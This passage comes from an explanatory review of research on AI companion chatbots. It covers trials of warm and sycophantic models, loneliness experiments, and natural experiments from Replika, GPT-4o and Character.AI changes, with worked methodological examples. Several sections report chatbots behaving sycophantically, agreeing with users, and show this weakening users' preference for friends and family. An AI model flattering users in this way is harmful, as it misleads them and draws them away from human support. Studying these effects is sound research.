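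In the example of the affectionate companion, approval rose from six in ten to seven in ten. If its users responded like these participants, approval among the same people would probably have fallen as the novelty wore off. The rise would then be more likely to have come from better replies or a change in who was rating.

Sadness about the end of the conversations increased by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions. But most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. The survey asked whether they were sad that their conversations were finished "this week", which by then meant a more lasting end. The 6-point difference between warm and cold versions is stronger evidence of attachment, because everyone faced the same ending.

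People's wish for future AI companionship is the clearest sign in this trial that a model can change what they want. After adjustment for their initial answers, people who had used a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship than people who had used a cold one (95 per cent confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Because versions were assigned at random, they are the likely cause of the difference. But everyone talked to some version of the model, so the warm versions may have increased the wish, the cold ones reduced it, or both. The question also measured intentions, which people may not act on. Discussing emotional topics instead of policy had a somewhat larger effect, of 7.5 points.

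Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and were lower with the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a strength of 0.28. Their vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score on a separate test rose from 37 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, so some of the effects may have come from the model agreeing with users as well as from its warmth.

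### One conversation or a month of them

To see whether repeated use mattered, Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people had just one session with a randomly assigned version. About 87 per cent returned a month later for a follow-up survey. By then, people who had talked to warm versions were 1.3 points more likely to want AI companionship than people who had talked to cold ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

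The month-long participants also wanted companionship more than the single-session participants did. At the end of each study, people could choose to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. In the month-long study, 44 per cent did so, and the odds of saying goodbye were about twice those in the single-session study.

But participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. Although both groups came from the same recruitment pool, people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may have liked chatbots more from the start. Comparing the warm and cold versions within each study avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that repeated use matters, but the two estimates still come from different groups of people.

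Using a warm version of the AI for four weeks, rather than a cold one, had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, which combined well-being, anxiety and depression, was zero standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, based on loneliness and social connections, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average difference between the versions unlikely, but this comparison doesn't show whether either version was better than using no AI.

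People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The policy group did better than the single-session group, while the emotional group did about the same as the single-session group. This suggests that emotional conversations lacked a benefit that policy conversations provided, rather than causing direct harm, but the comparison with the single-session group was not randomised.

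Kirk and colleagues also looked for a pattern that might signal dependence, in which people liked the model less over time but became sadder about losing it. About 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For emotional conversations with a warm model, compared with policy debates with a cold one, the estimate was one more person in every 11. The classification used only the direction of each person's trend, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. The last-week rise in sadness could also have added people to this group.

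### A chatbot that takes the user's side

A chatbot's agreement can change what people want even when its tone stays the same. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those given a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day for three weeks. The models had the same instructions about tone and style and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

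People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic model than among those with the neutral one. The sycophantic-model group was also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations.

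Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic and neutral models as the weeks passed. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so this is unlikely to be due to their having more information about the users. Kirk's participants felt less understood over time. The trials used different models and schedules, and many of Kirk's participants were debating policy, so it's hard to know why the results differ.

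In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three models and chose the one they would most like to keep using. The sycophantic model was the most popular, chosen by 54.6 per cent. Random assignment in the three-week trial therefore probably gave many people a model they would not have chosen. The trial's average results don't show whether sycophancy has a stronger effect on people who prefer it.

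### Does a companion make people less lonely?

De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness immediately. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with another person. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who did nothing. The researchers had excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, but the results held when they included most of those people.

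The effect also depended on the type of chatbot. In another of their experiments, with 1,381 people, an empathetic companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points after 15 minutes. An unemotional assistant reduced it by 2.1 points, and a chatbot limited to simple tasks such as arithmetic did not reduce it.

To test whether the benefit lasted, De Freitas and colleagues asked people to talk to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported its loneliness. Averaged over the week, the chatbot group's loneliness score fell from 36.6 before each conversation to 30.7 afterwards, which was also lower than the control group's score.

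But loneliness declined at least as fast over the week in the control group, whose average scores on the second, third and fifth days were 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1. Just before chatting, the chatbot users were about as lonely as people without a chatbot, so the relief may have largely worn off by the next day. The dropout rate was also higher in the chatbot group (23 per cent) than in the control group (14 per cent), although the researchers got similar results when they included the dropouts.

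Trials that measured loneliness after several weeks have been less favourable. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes an experiment, led by Ruo-Ning Li, that assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day. After two weeks, only those who texted another student were less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suggests that people also need to feel they are giving support.

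First-semester students had much to gain from meeting one another, so a random peer might help less in a group with settled friendships. The comparison is still useful because it shows what a chatbot might replace. An app that leaves loneliness unchanged could still do harm if people would otherwise have used the time to make a friend.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no significant effect on social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, they would probably have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

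A much larger trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. Some French adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a *Fortune* article, reports that 12,365 people took part and that the AI group found their conversations pleasant.

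Participants knew which group they were in, and a month of discussing their personal lives may have made them more aware of being lonely. The change in dinners is harder to explain this way. Participants chose their own AI tool, which made the trial closer to ordinary use than one that assigned a single model. But they had not chosen to have daily personal conversations, so the results might not apply to people who seek out a companion.

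The timing of the measurements may explain much of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness immediately after a conversation, whereas the others asked how people were doing after weeks of use. A chatbot could provide relief for an hour but leave someone no better off, or lonelier, after a month.

### How self-selection returns inside a trial

Random assignment removes self-selection only from the comparison between the assigned groups. If researchers instead compare people who chose to use a chatbot more with people who used it less, those people may have already differed before the experiment began.

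In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Most participants (71.5 per cent) had never used a companion chatbot. The study had no group without AI.

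Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, though individual averages ranged from 1 to nearly 28. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever condition they were in.

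The second finding is not a randomised result, so something else, such as a failing marriage, could have made someone both chat for longer and feel lonelier. Fang and colleagues adjusted only for how lonely people were at the start.

Adjusting for how much people chose to use the chatbot can also distort the comparison between randomised groups. The first version of the paper reported less loneliness with voice than with text after adjusting for daily use. But voice had increased use, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one.

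Here is an invented example of how that could mislead. Suppose 100 people use text and 100 use voice, and 30 in each group are having a bad month that will make them lonelier whatever they do:

1. With text, only the 30 people having a bad month chat for ten minutes a day. The other 70 chat for three.
2. Voice is more entertaining, so 30 of the other 70 also chat for ten minutes, along with the 30 having a bad month.
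3. Among people who chat for ten minutes, everyone in the text group is having a bad month, compared with half of the voice group. Voice therefore seems to protect people from loneliness.
4. Among people who chat for three minutes, nobody in either group is having a bad month, so there is no difference to offset the false benefit.

Comparing all 100 people in each group would correctly show no effect. Something similar may explain why the paper's first version found benefits from voice but the revised version found no significant effects, although the example doesn't prove it.

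The same problem arises when researchers try to explain why a chatbot changed someone. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw their chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. But the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbot, and not how humanlike people found it. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and this desire could also have influenced how they judged its impact.

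### Taking AI away from existing users

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All of them had already been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

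Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This small effect would move a typical person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. People in the two-week group also reported more in-person interactions and social support. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The people who had taken the longer break still reported using AI less, which may partly explain this difference. However, the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in AI use between the groups.

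Eighty-four per cent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. A fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. This could reduce loneliness even if they had not been using AI for companionship. The trial therefore provides better evidence about turning to a chatbot instead of people for everyday help than about replacing a friend or partner with one.

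Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded the people who valued it most, whether for work or for company. People deeply attached to a companion might refuse, and losing it could affect them very differently than it affected the participants. They might benefit more from seeing other people, or they might grieve.

About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, who received a much smaller bonus. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this difference in dropout, but Lee's method for bounding the effect would probably give a range that includes zero. Only 442 of the original 625 people, or 71 per cent, answered the follow-up survey. Of the two-week group who completed the final survey, 19 per cent had broken the rules by using AI.

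Loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but not among those who used it for longer each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over time. But account age was not randomly assigned, so differences in who joined early and stayed could also explain the result.

Zhao and colleagues argue that removal experiments will become more important as fewer people remain who have never used AI. Removal experiments can be used to study existing users, which trials of newcomers can't. But none of the trials described here took a companion away from people who had chosen one for companionship, so the effect on those users is still largely untested.

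### Paid participants and chosen companions

These trials may have little to do with companionship. Kirk's participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses, to talk to an assigned model for a few minutes on weekdays, and they may have kept coming back for the money. A devoted Replika user may have chosen a character, shaped its personality and talked to it for hours a day over several years.

Participants' behavior after two of the trials gives this objection some support, since it suggests that being assigned a chatbot doesn't always create much desire to keep using it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's study, word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. UBC reports that students who had texted another person were more likely to keep up the routine than those who had used the chatbot.

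The objection is strongest against findings of no effect, because two hours a day for a year might change someone's well-being even if ten minutes a day for a month doesn't. It is weaker against the effects that researchers did find. Kirk's participants all had the same pay and schedule, so payment can't explain why their wish for future companionship depended on which model they had used. This is evidence that a model can change what people want even under fairly artificial conditions, but it doesn't show how large the change would be among people who choose a companion.

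Payment also kept people in the trial who might have deleted an ordinary app. Before the experiments began, Kirk and colleagues divided participants into "enthusiasts" (56 per cent) and "sceptics" (44 per cent) based on their attitudes to humanlike AI. Since 91 per cent of participants completed the month-long trial, most of both groups must have stayed. The trial is therefore a good test of whether a model changes its users, but a poor guide to which users would stop using it. On a real companion platform, many sceptics might leave in the first week. Average approval of a warm model could then rise even as each remaining user grew tired of it.

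## Model updates and bans as natural experiments

Companies do something that researchers running trials have mostly avoided: they change or withdraw companions that people chose for themselves and may have talked to for years. Users don't choose the date. If they change suddenly on the day the model does, the update looks like the cause. Reverse causation is hard to imagine, because a woman can't bring about a worldwide update to Replika by having a lonely week. But treating an update or a ban as a natural experiment requires four premises:

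1. The timing of the change had nothing to do with how users were already changing.
2. Nothing else that mattered to them changed at the same time.
3. Researchers observe the same people before and after.
4. People's reactions to losing something show what their earlier use of it had done to them.

An update may have caused users' distress even if that distress doesn't show whether using the companion had already changed them.

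### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, Replika let people who had signed up before 1 February restore the earlier version.

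De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. They used software to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral. On an average day, users wrote 24 positive and 23 negative posts before the removal, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts after it. Posts containing phrases that suggest mental-health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 in total before the removal (0.13 per cent of posts) to 63 after it (0.65 per cent).

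The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point around the same date in 2022, and it fell by 4 points after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023. A seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

The timing is also unusually good for research, because the regulator was responding to concerns about children, and there is no sign that it acted because adult users' moods were changing. But news of the order could also have affected users' moods. The order came with the threat of a fine of up to €20 million, or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, and some users may have feared that the app would close. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, which suggests that the removal mattered more than news of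 the order.

It is harder to show that the same people became unhappier. Posts on the forums rose from 93 a day to 374. Suppose the usual 93 posts had continued, with 23 of them still negative. If 118 of the 281 extra posts (42 per cent) were negative, the forums would show the entire rise even if no regular poster had become unhappier. The extra posts may have come from quiet users whom the removal had upset, in which case it did harm them. But nobody knows how those users felt in January, when they weren't posting. Comparing only people who posted in both months would help, although people may also post more when something has gone wrong.

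De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit comparison can't establish causation, so they also ran experiments with imagined updates. In one, they asked 320 users of companion apps to picture an update that either left their companion as it was or made it cold towards them. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 51 with the cold companion and 8 with the unchanged one. Among people told they could restore the old version, expected mourning for the cold companion averaged 39.

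In another experiment, some participants imagined an update that let their companion love hundreds of other users at once. They agreed that the companion would be more capable, but they expected to mourn more than participants who imagined no change (40 points compared with 14). Because participants were randomly assigned, the imagined change caused these differences, but people may misjudge how they would feel after a real update.

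### Thirty disruptions and an interrupted time series

A single event can always coincide with something else. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, a company withdrew a whole service, a character or a model. The others included new underlying models, message limits and stricter filters. Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough activity on Reddit to study the response. The researchers gathered 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after.

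They used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates what would have happened without an event from a group's own past. Researchers fit a trend to the earlier period, extend it beyond the event, and measure how far the real figures depart from it. Unlike difference-in-differences, the method can work without a comparison group, though Do and colleagues added three control forums. In simplified form, their model for each event is:

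before the event: expected level = baseline + β × t + λ × (control forums)

from the event onwards: expected level = the same + θ + ψ × t

Here t is the number of days since the event, and is negative before it. The trend before the event is β, the immediate jump is θ, and the change in trend afterwards is ψ.

Suppose 4 per cent of a forum's posts express anxiety 90 days before an update, and the share grows by 0.01 percentage points a day. On that trend, it would reach 4.9 per cent on the day of the update. If the actual figure is 5.9 per cent, θ is 1 point. Ten days later, the trend would have reached 5.0 per cent. If the actual figure is then 5.5 per cent, the gap has halved, so ψ is −0.05 points a day.

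The control forums, which are about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help account for wider changes in mood. If anxiety in a companion forum usually rises and falls with anxiety in the mental-health forum, the model adjusts for this through λ. Do and colleagues also estimated θ for all 19 events together, which pulls each value towards the average for similar events. A small forum with erratic figures is therefore less likely to produce an extreme estimate.

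The table shows the immediate changes reported for an average event. The first three rows show changes in the odds that a post expresses the given feeling. The last row shows the change in the emotional intensity of language associated with grief.

| Outcome | Immediate change | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Anxiety** | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| **Stress** | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
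| **Suicidal expression** | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| **Intensity of grief language** | +0.23 standard deviations | about −0.13 to +0.58 |

These changes are modest. If 1 per cent of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts, the estimated increase would raise that to about 1.1 per cent. Two of the four intervals include zero. Do and colleagues kept those results because they were controlling how often they got the direction of an effect wrong, which is a weaker test than requiring intervals to exclude zero. The average changes in loneliness and depression failed even that test. After an initial jump, the odds of stress began to fall by about 0.4 per cent a day.

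Reactions were stronger when a company took away something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to have intimate conversations. Relative to the change after other disruptions, the odds of suicidal expression were 46 per cent higher (interval 10 to 91 per cent) and the odds of loneliness were 35 per cent higher. Loneliness also rose more when a company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. These comparisons divide only 19 events into groups, so one or two unusual events could affect the results greatly.

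### How the choice of events affects the result

Do and colleagues included complete shutdowns and losses of access regardless of how users responded. They included other disruptions only if there was a documented negative reaction. They wanted to exclude trivial updates, but for most of their 30 events this rule selects on the outcome they were measuring.

Suppose a company releases twenty small updates in a year and none affects anyone's mood. Its forum will still have better and worse fortnights. Researchers who study only the updates that drew complaints will tend to pick those that happened to come before a bad fortnight, and will wrongly find that updates increase distress. The list used by Do and colleagues may overrepresent controversial events, as they acknowledge. Their averages therefore describe disruptions that cause an outcry or end access, and are weak evidence about routine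 updates.

The listing rule is less likely to explain why losing part of a relationship led to stronger reactions. All eight disruptions that left the relationship's main features in place were of kinds listed only if they drew a bad reaction. The more severe group included all eleven withdrawals, which did not need a bad reaction to be listed. Selection would therefore tend to make the two groups' reactions look more alike.

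The timing of the disruptions is another difficulty. Eleven of the 30 had commercial or organisational causes, such as a failed funding round. If a service closes because most of its users have left, the remaining users who grieve its loss will be unusually attached. About half of the disruptions were responses to safety concerns or to legal and other outside rules, and some of these may have followed a period of distress among users. The model can account for a steady earlier trend, but not for a sudden crisis that both upset users and prompted the company to act.

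Do and colleagues measured whole forums, so their results, like the Replika study's, may reflect different people posting after a disruption. The topics people discuss also change. After Replika removed erotic role-play, forum moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. The classifier for suicidal expression was trained on posts from a forum for suicidal people, so it might have counted some of the discussion around such links even when the writer was only worried about others.

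### What grief reveals about earlier use

If the updates caused real distress, people must have been attached to their companions when they lost them. But they could have become attached in different ways.

Two hypothetical Replika users both score 60 out of 100 for attachment on the day of an update. Maria wanted constant company and would have scored 60 with any chatbot, however plain. Jon would have scored 10 with a plainer one, but a year of endearments from this model raised his score to 60. In the earlier notation, both have a Y₁ of 60. Maria's Y₀ is also 60, so the model-induced change is zero, while Jon's Y₀ is 10 and the change is 50. If the company removes the endearments, both may grieve equally, so researchers could infer Y₁ from their grief but not Y₀.

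Comparing long-standing users with newcomers wouldn't solve this. If people with two years of conversations grieved more, their attachment might have grown with use, or less attached people might have left earlier. De Freitas and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. Lifetime subscribers felt closer to it than people who paid by the month or year. Long commitment may deepen attachment, but people who are already attached are also more likely to buy a lifetime subscription.

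Users' grief over the replacement of GPT-4o is better known. In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, then restored it as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. One user wrote of a companion they had named, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks.

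The posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged almost four posts each, and everyone in the sample had used a protest hashtag. Lai had no earlier posts from the same people for comparison. The study helps explain what these users felt they had lost, but it can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT users or when they began.

Some of the anger was about being forced to change models. Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as other posts to refer to users' rights (28 per cent compared with 15), but not clearly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. People can resent a forced change to a product without being attached to it, so the amount of protest is a poor measure of attachment.

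Dai and colleagues examined the same week on r/ChatGPT, the main Reddit forum for the product. Of 1,332 posts complaining about the change, at least 406, or 30 per cent, involved companionship, therapy or other emotional engagement. In a usage analysis they cite, companionship and social-emotional issues accounted for only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Dai and colleagues see the difference as a sign of how much these uses matter to people, but it would also appear if the most attached users were the most likely to post.

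### What users lost when they lost GPT-4o

Many users described GPT-4o's successors as cold. After OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether those successors were less empathetic. Keeman and Keeman ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects including grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot, five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored each of the 2,100 replies on six scales from 1 to 10.

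Empathy scores were almost the same, at 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini (p = 0.115). The newer models were better at recognising a crisis, with the average score rising from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. They were worse at avoiding unsafe advice. The average score for this fell from 9.70 to 9.28, and in the conversation about panic attacks it fell from 9.68 to 7.64. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy.

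The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The empathy scores were so close to the top of the scale that the test could have missed a real difference. The replies also came from OpenAI's interface for developers, with one short instruction to be warm and supportive, whereas ChatGPT users had their own settings and, in some cases, months of saved memories. GPT-5-mini was also a smaller model than GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025.

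The scripted user sent the same next message whatever the model had said. A real user might confide more after a playful reply and withdraw after a formal one, so a small difference in manner could grow over a conversation.

Still, the study makes it harder to assume that the "treatment" in August 2025 was a reduction in warmth. Users got a new model that handled risk differently, lost a familiar way of talking, and for a few days couldn't choose their model. Because these changes happened together, the protests can't show which one caused the distress. Restoring GPT-4o as an option didn't separate them either, because users then decided for themselves whether to return. The trial by Kirk and colleagues had a much clearer treatment because they changed the warmth of a single model and assigned the versions at random.

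### The arrival of GPT-4o

Researchers can learn more about whether models create attachment from a model's release than from its removal, because they can look for attachment that was not there before. Dai and colleagues collected 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to identify recurring themes and a language model to label each post. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and posts about using it for therapy both began to increase more quickly around GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

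Dai and colleagues used a simpler method related to interrupted time series. They modelled each theme's frequency as connected straight lines that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples of the posts and reported a bend if it appeared in at least half of them. Both themes bent upwards at GPT-4o's release. But because the lines could bend only on release dates, a change that began a few weeks before or after could also have shown up as a bend at that release. They note that ChatGPT's memory feature had arrived in April 2024, and they make no formal causal claim.

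The increase was also gradual. The researchers designed a test that could have monitored posts as they came in. Its first alert about therapy posts would have come on 29 October 2024, more than five months after the release. Attachment might well take months to develop, but a slowly changing user base would also produce a gradual rise.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and announced more features for free users the same day (OpenAI, *Spring Update*, 2024). Free users had until then been limited to GPT-3.5, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces new free model GPT-4o and ChatGPT for desktop*. They would now get GPT-4o up to a message limit, after which ChatGPT would switch them back to GPT-3.5 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*). They would also get memory, web answers and file uploads over the following weeks. The launch included a Mac app for paying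 users and a new design meant to feel "friendlier and more conversational".

ChatGPT already had a free version, but the launch made it much better, which could have attracted new users and persuaded others to stay. People with little money for a therapist, for example, might have had more reason to try it. The change was also smaller for paying users, who already had GPT-4, than for free users, who moved from a much weaker model and returned to it whenever they reached their limit.

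The posts can't show whether existing users changed or different people started posting. About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted in the forum before, and the median user posted only once in three years. The 2,926 posts about attachment came from 2,665 people, so hardly anyone described their relationship with ChatGPT both before and after GPT-4o.

Following people who were already paying before May 2024 would be more informative, since the wider free access would not have affected them directly. If they became more attached after the switch, new members could not be the reason. Even then, the increase could be due to the new design that arrived with the model, or to months of further use.

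### An age cutoff at Character.AI

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. It first limited them to two hours a day. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) gives 25 November as the planned start of the full ban.

Character.AI's ban on minors clearly changed the composition of its user base. Blake and colleagues studied the platform's official community on Discord, a chat service, and found that half of the community's most engaged users were aged 13 to 17. These Discord users aren't representative of everyone on Character.AI, but the finding suggests that the company may have excluded many of its keenest users. Removing them could have immediately lowered average approval, even if no adult changed their mind.

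The age limit also makes a better comparison possible. Someone born on 20 November 2007 had just turned 18 when the bar began and could carry on chatting. Someone born a few weeks later could not. The two are otherwise likely to be very similar, because small differences in birth date are close to random. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers compare people on either side of a cutoff like this one:

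effect of the bar = average outcome just below 18 − average outcome just above 18

Researchers would include people within perhaps a few months of age 18, fit a line relating age to loneliness on each side of the cutoff, and measure the gap between the two lines at 18. If loneliness otherwise changes smoothly with age, a sudden gap suggests that the ban had an effect. Unlike a study of forum posts, this design could include people who never wrote about their companions.

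Comparing users just under and just over 18 assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at that age, which isn't quite true. People gain legal rights at 18, and other apps may remove restrictions. Researchers could check for a gap at the same age in 2024, before the ban existed, and subtract any they found.

The users closest to the cutoff also lost the least, since someone a week short of 18 had to wait only a week. To study the effect of months without the chatbot, researchers would have to include people further from their birthday, who would differ more from the adults. The design is therefore best suited to short-term effects, and some of those may be reactions to the loss itself. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes users who experienced age restrictions as losing a way of coping and wanted time to adjust. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn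 (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that people whose companions ended through updates, safety measures or shutdowns reported grief comparable to human loss. A rise in distress in December could therefore be weak evidence of whether the same teenagers would be better or worse off by summer.

False ages are a more serious threat. If researchers relied on the ages in the company's records, they would count 17-year-olds who had claimed to be older as adults. The teenagers most determined to keep their companions would have the strongest reason to lie, so self-selection would again bias the comparison at the cutoff. An unusually large number of accounts with a recorded age just above 18 would be a warning sign. Researchers would do better to use ages that people gave in an independent survey before the October announcement.

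With reliable ages, researchers could also adjust for users who got around the ban. Suppose 40 per cent of people just over 18 use open-ended chat, and 20 per cent of those just under 18 still use it by entering false birth dates. The ban has reduced use by 20 percentage points. If average loneliness is 1 point higher just below the cutoff, stopping raised loneliness by an estimated 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 points, among those who stopped because of the ban. This assumes that the ban affected loneliness only by stopping people from chatting. The estimate also applies only to people who obeyed the ban, and the most attached users may be the least likely to do so.

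Teenagers could also have moved to another companion app or to a general assistant. If most did, researchers might find no gap in loneliness at 18 even if companion chatbots have a large effect, because both groups would still be using one. The comparison would measure the effect of losing Character.AI when many alternatives are available. To estimate the effect of chatbot companionship in general, researchers would need to record everything participants used instead.

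No published study appears to have used this cutoff. The ban is on Do and colleagues' list of disruptions, but they analyse forums where people of all ages post together.

Replika created a different cutoff when it restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before 1 February 2023. Nobody signing up in late January could have known the date would matter, and people can't easily falsify a joining date that the company recorded. But the users closest to the cutoff had been talking to their Replikas for only a few days when the feature disappeared. Comparing them would reveal little about someone who had spent two years with the same companion.

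## What outside researchers can and cannot see

A study of Replika's joining-date cutoff would need each user's joining date, and only the company has a full list. Outsiders face the same obstacle with most designs that could distinguish changes in individual users from changes in who uses the app.

### The records that separate the explanations

Researchers would need five records for each user, linked over time by a code that replaces the user's name. None of these records includes the text of a conversation.

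| Record | What researchers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| **Joining date** | Whether a rise came from existing users or newcomers, and how long each person had used the chatbot |
| **Model version at each session** | Whether users changed when the model did |
| **Experiment assignment** | Whether people using different versions already differed |
| **Ratings shown and answered** | Whether opinions changed or different people responded |
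| **Departures** | Whether the average moved because some users left |

The Character.AI follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions*, was done without access to the platform's model updates, moderation policies or design changes. Its researchers therefore couldn't determine whether Character.AI had changed during the study or how any change had affected users.

Even a list of the company's model release dates would have helped. Participants took the first survey between September 2024 and September 2025, and the second between August 2025 and May 2026. If the company had replaced its model in December 2025, some people would have finished the study before then and others after. Knowing that date, the researchers could have compared how much each group changed, although people who enrolled early may differ from those who enrolled late.

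The model version shows which model someone used, but not why they had it. Suppose subscribers get a new model a month before everyone else. They were probably more attached to their companions already, so comparing them with other users would exaggerate the model's effect. Experiment records show which users the company assigned at random. These records have to include people who never opened the app again, because leaving them out would bring back self-selection.

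To interpret ratings, researchers need to know how often the app asked for them as well as what people answered. Suppose an app requests 10,000 ratings in January and receives 1,000, of which 600 are approvals. In June, it receives 2,000 from the same number of requests, of which 1,400 are approvals. Approval among the answers has risen from 60 to 70 per cent. But if everyone had answered, approval could have been anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent in January and from 14 to 94 per cent in June. Researchers therefore can't tell whether approval rose among everyone asked without making an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

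Departures can disappear from a company's records. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the average attachment score rose from 52 to 61.3 only because casual users were more likely to leave. If the company deletes the records of everyone who leaves and later recalculates January's average, it will get 61.3 for January too, and the average will appear not to have changed. To avoid this, the company could keep a minimal record of each former user's joining date, leaving date, model versions and scores.

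### Whom the substitutes miss

Without company records, researchers have relied on surveys, donated chats, public posts and browser tracking.

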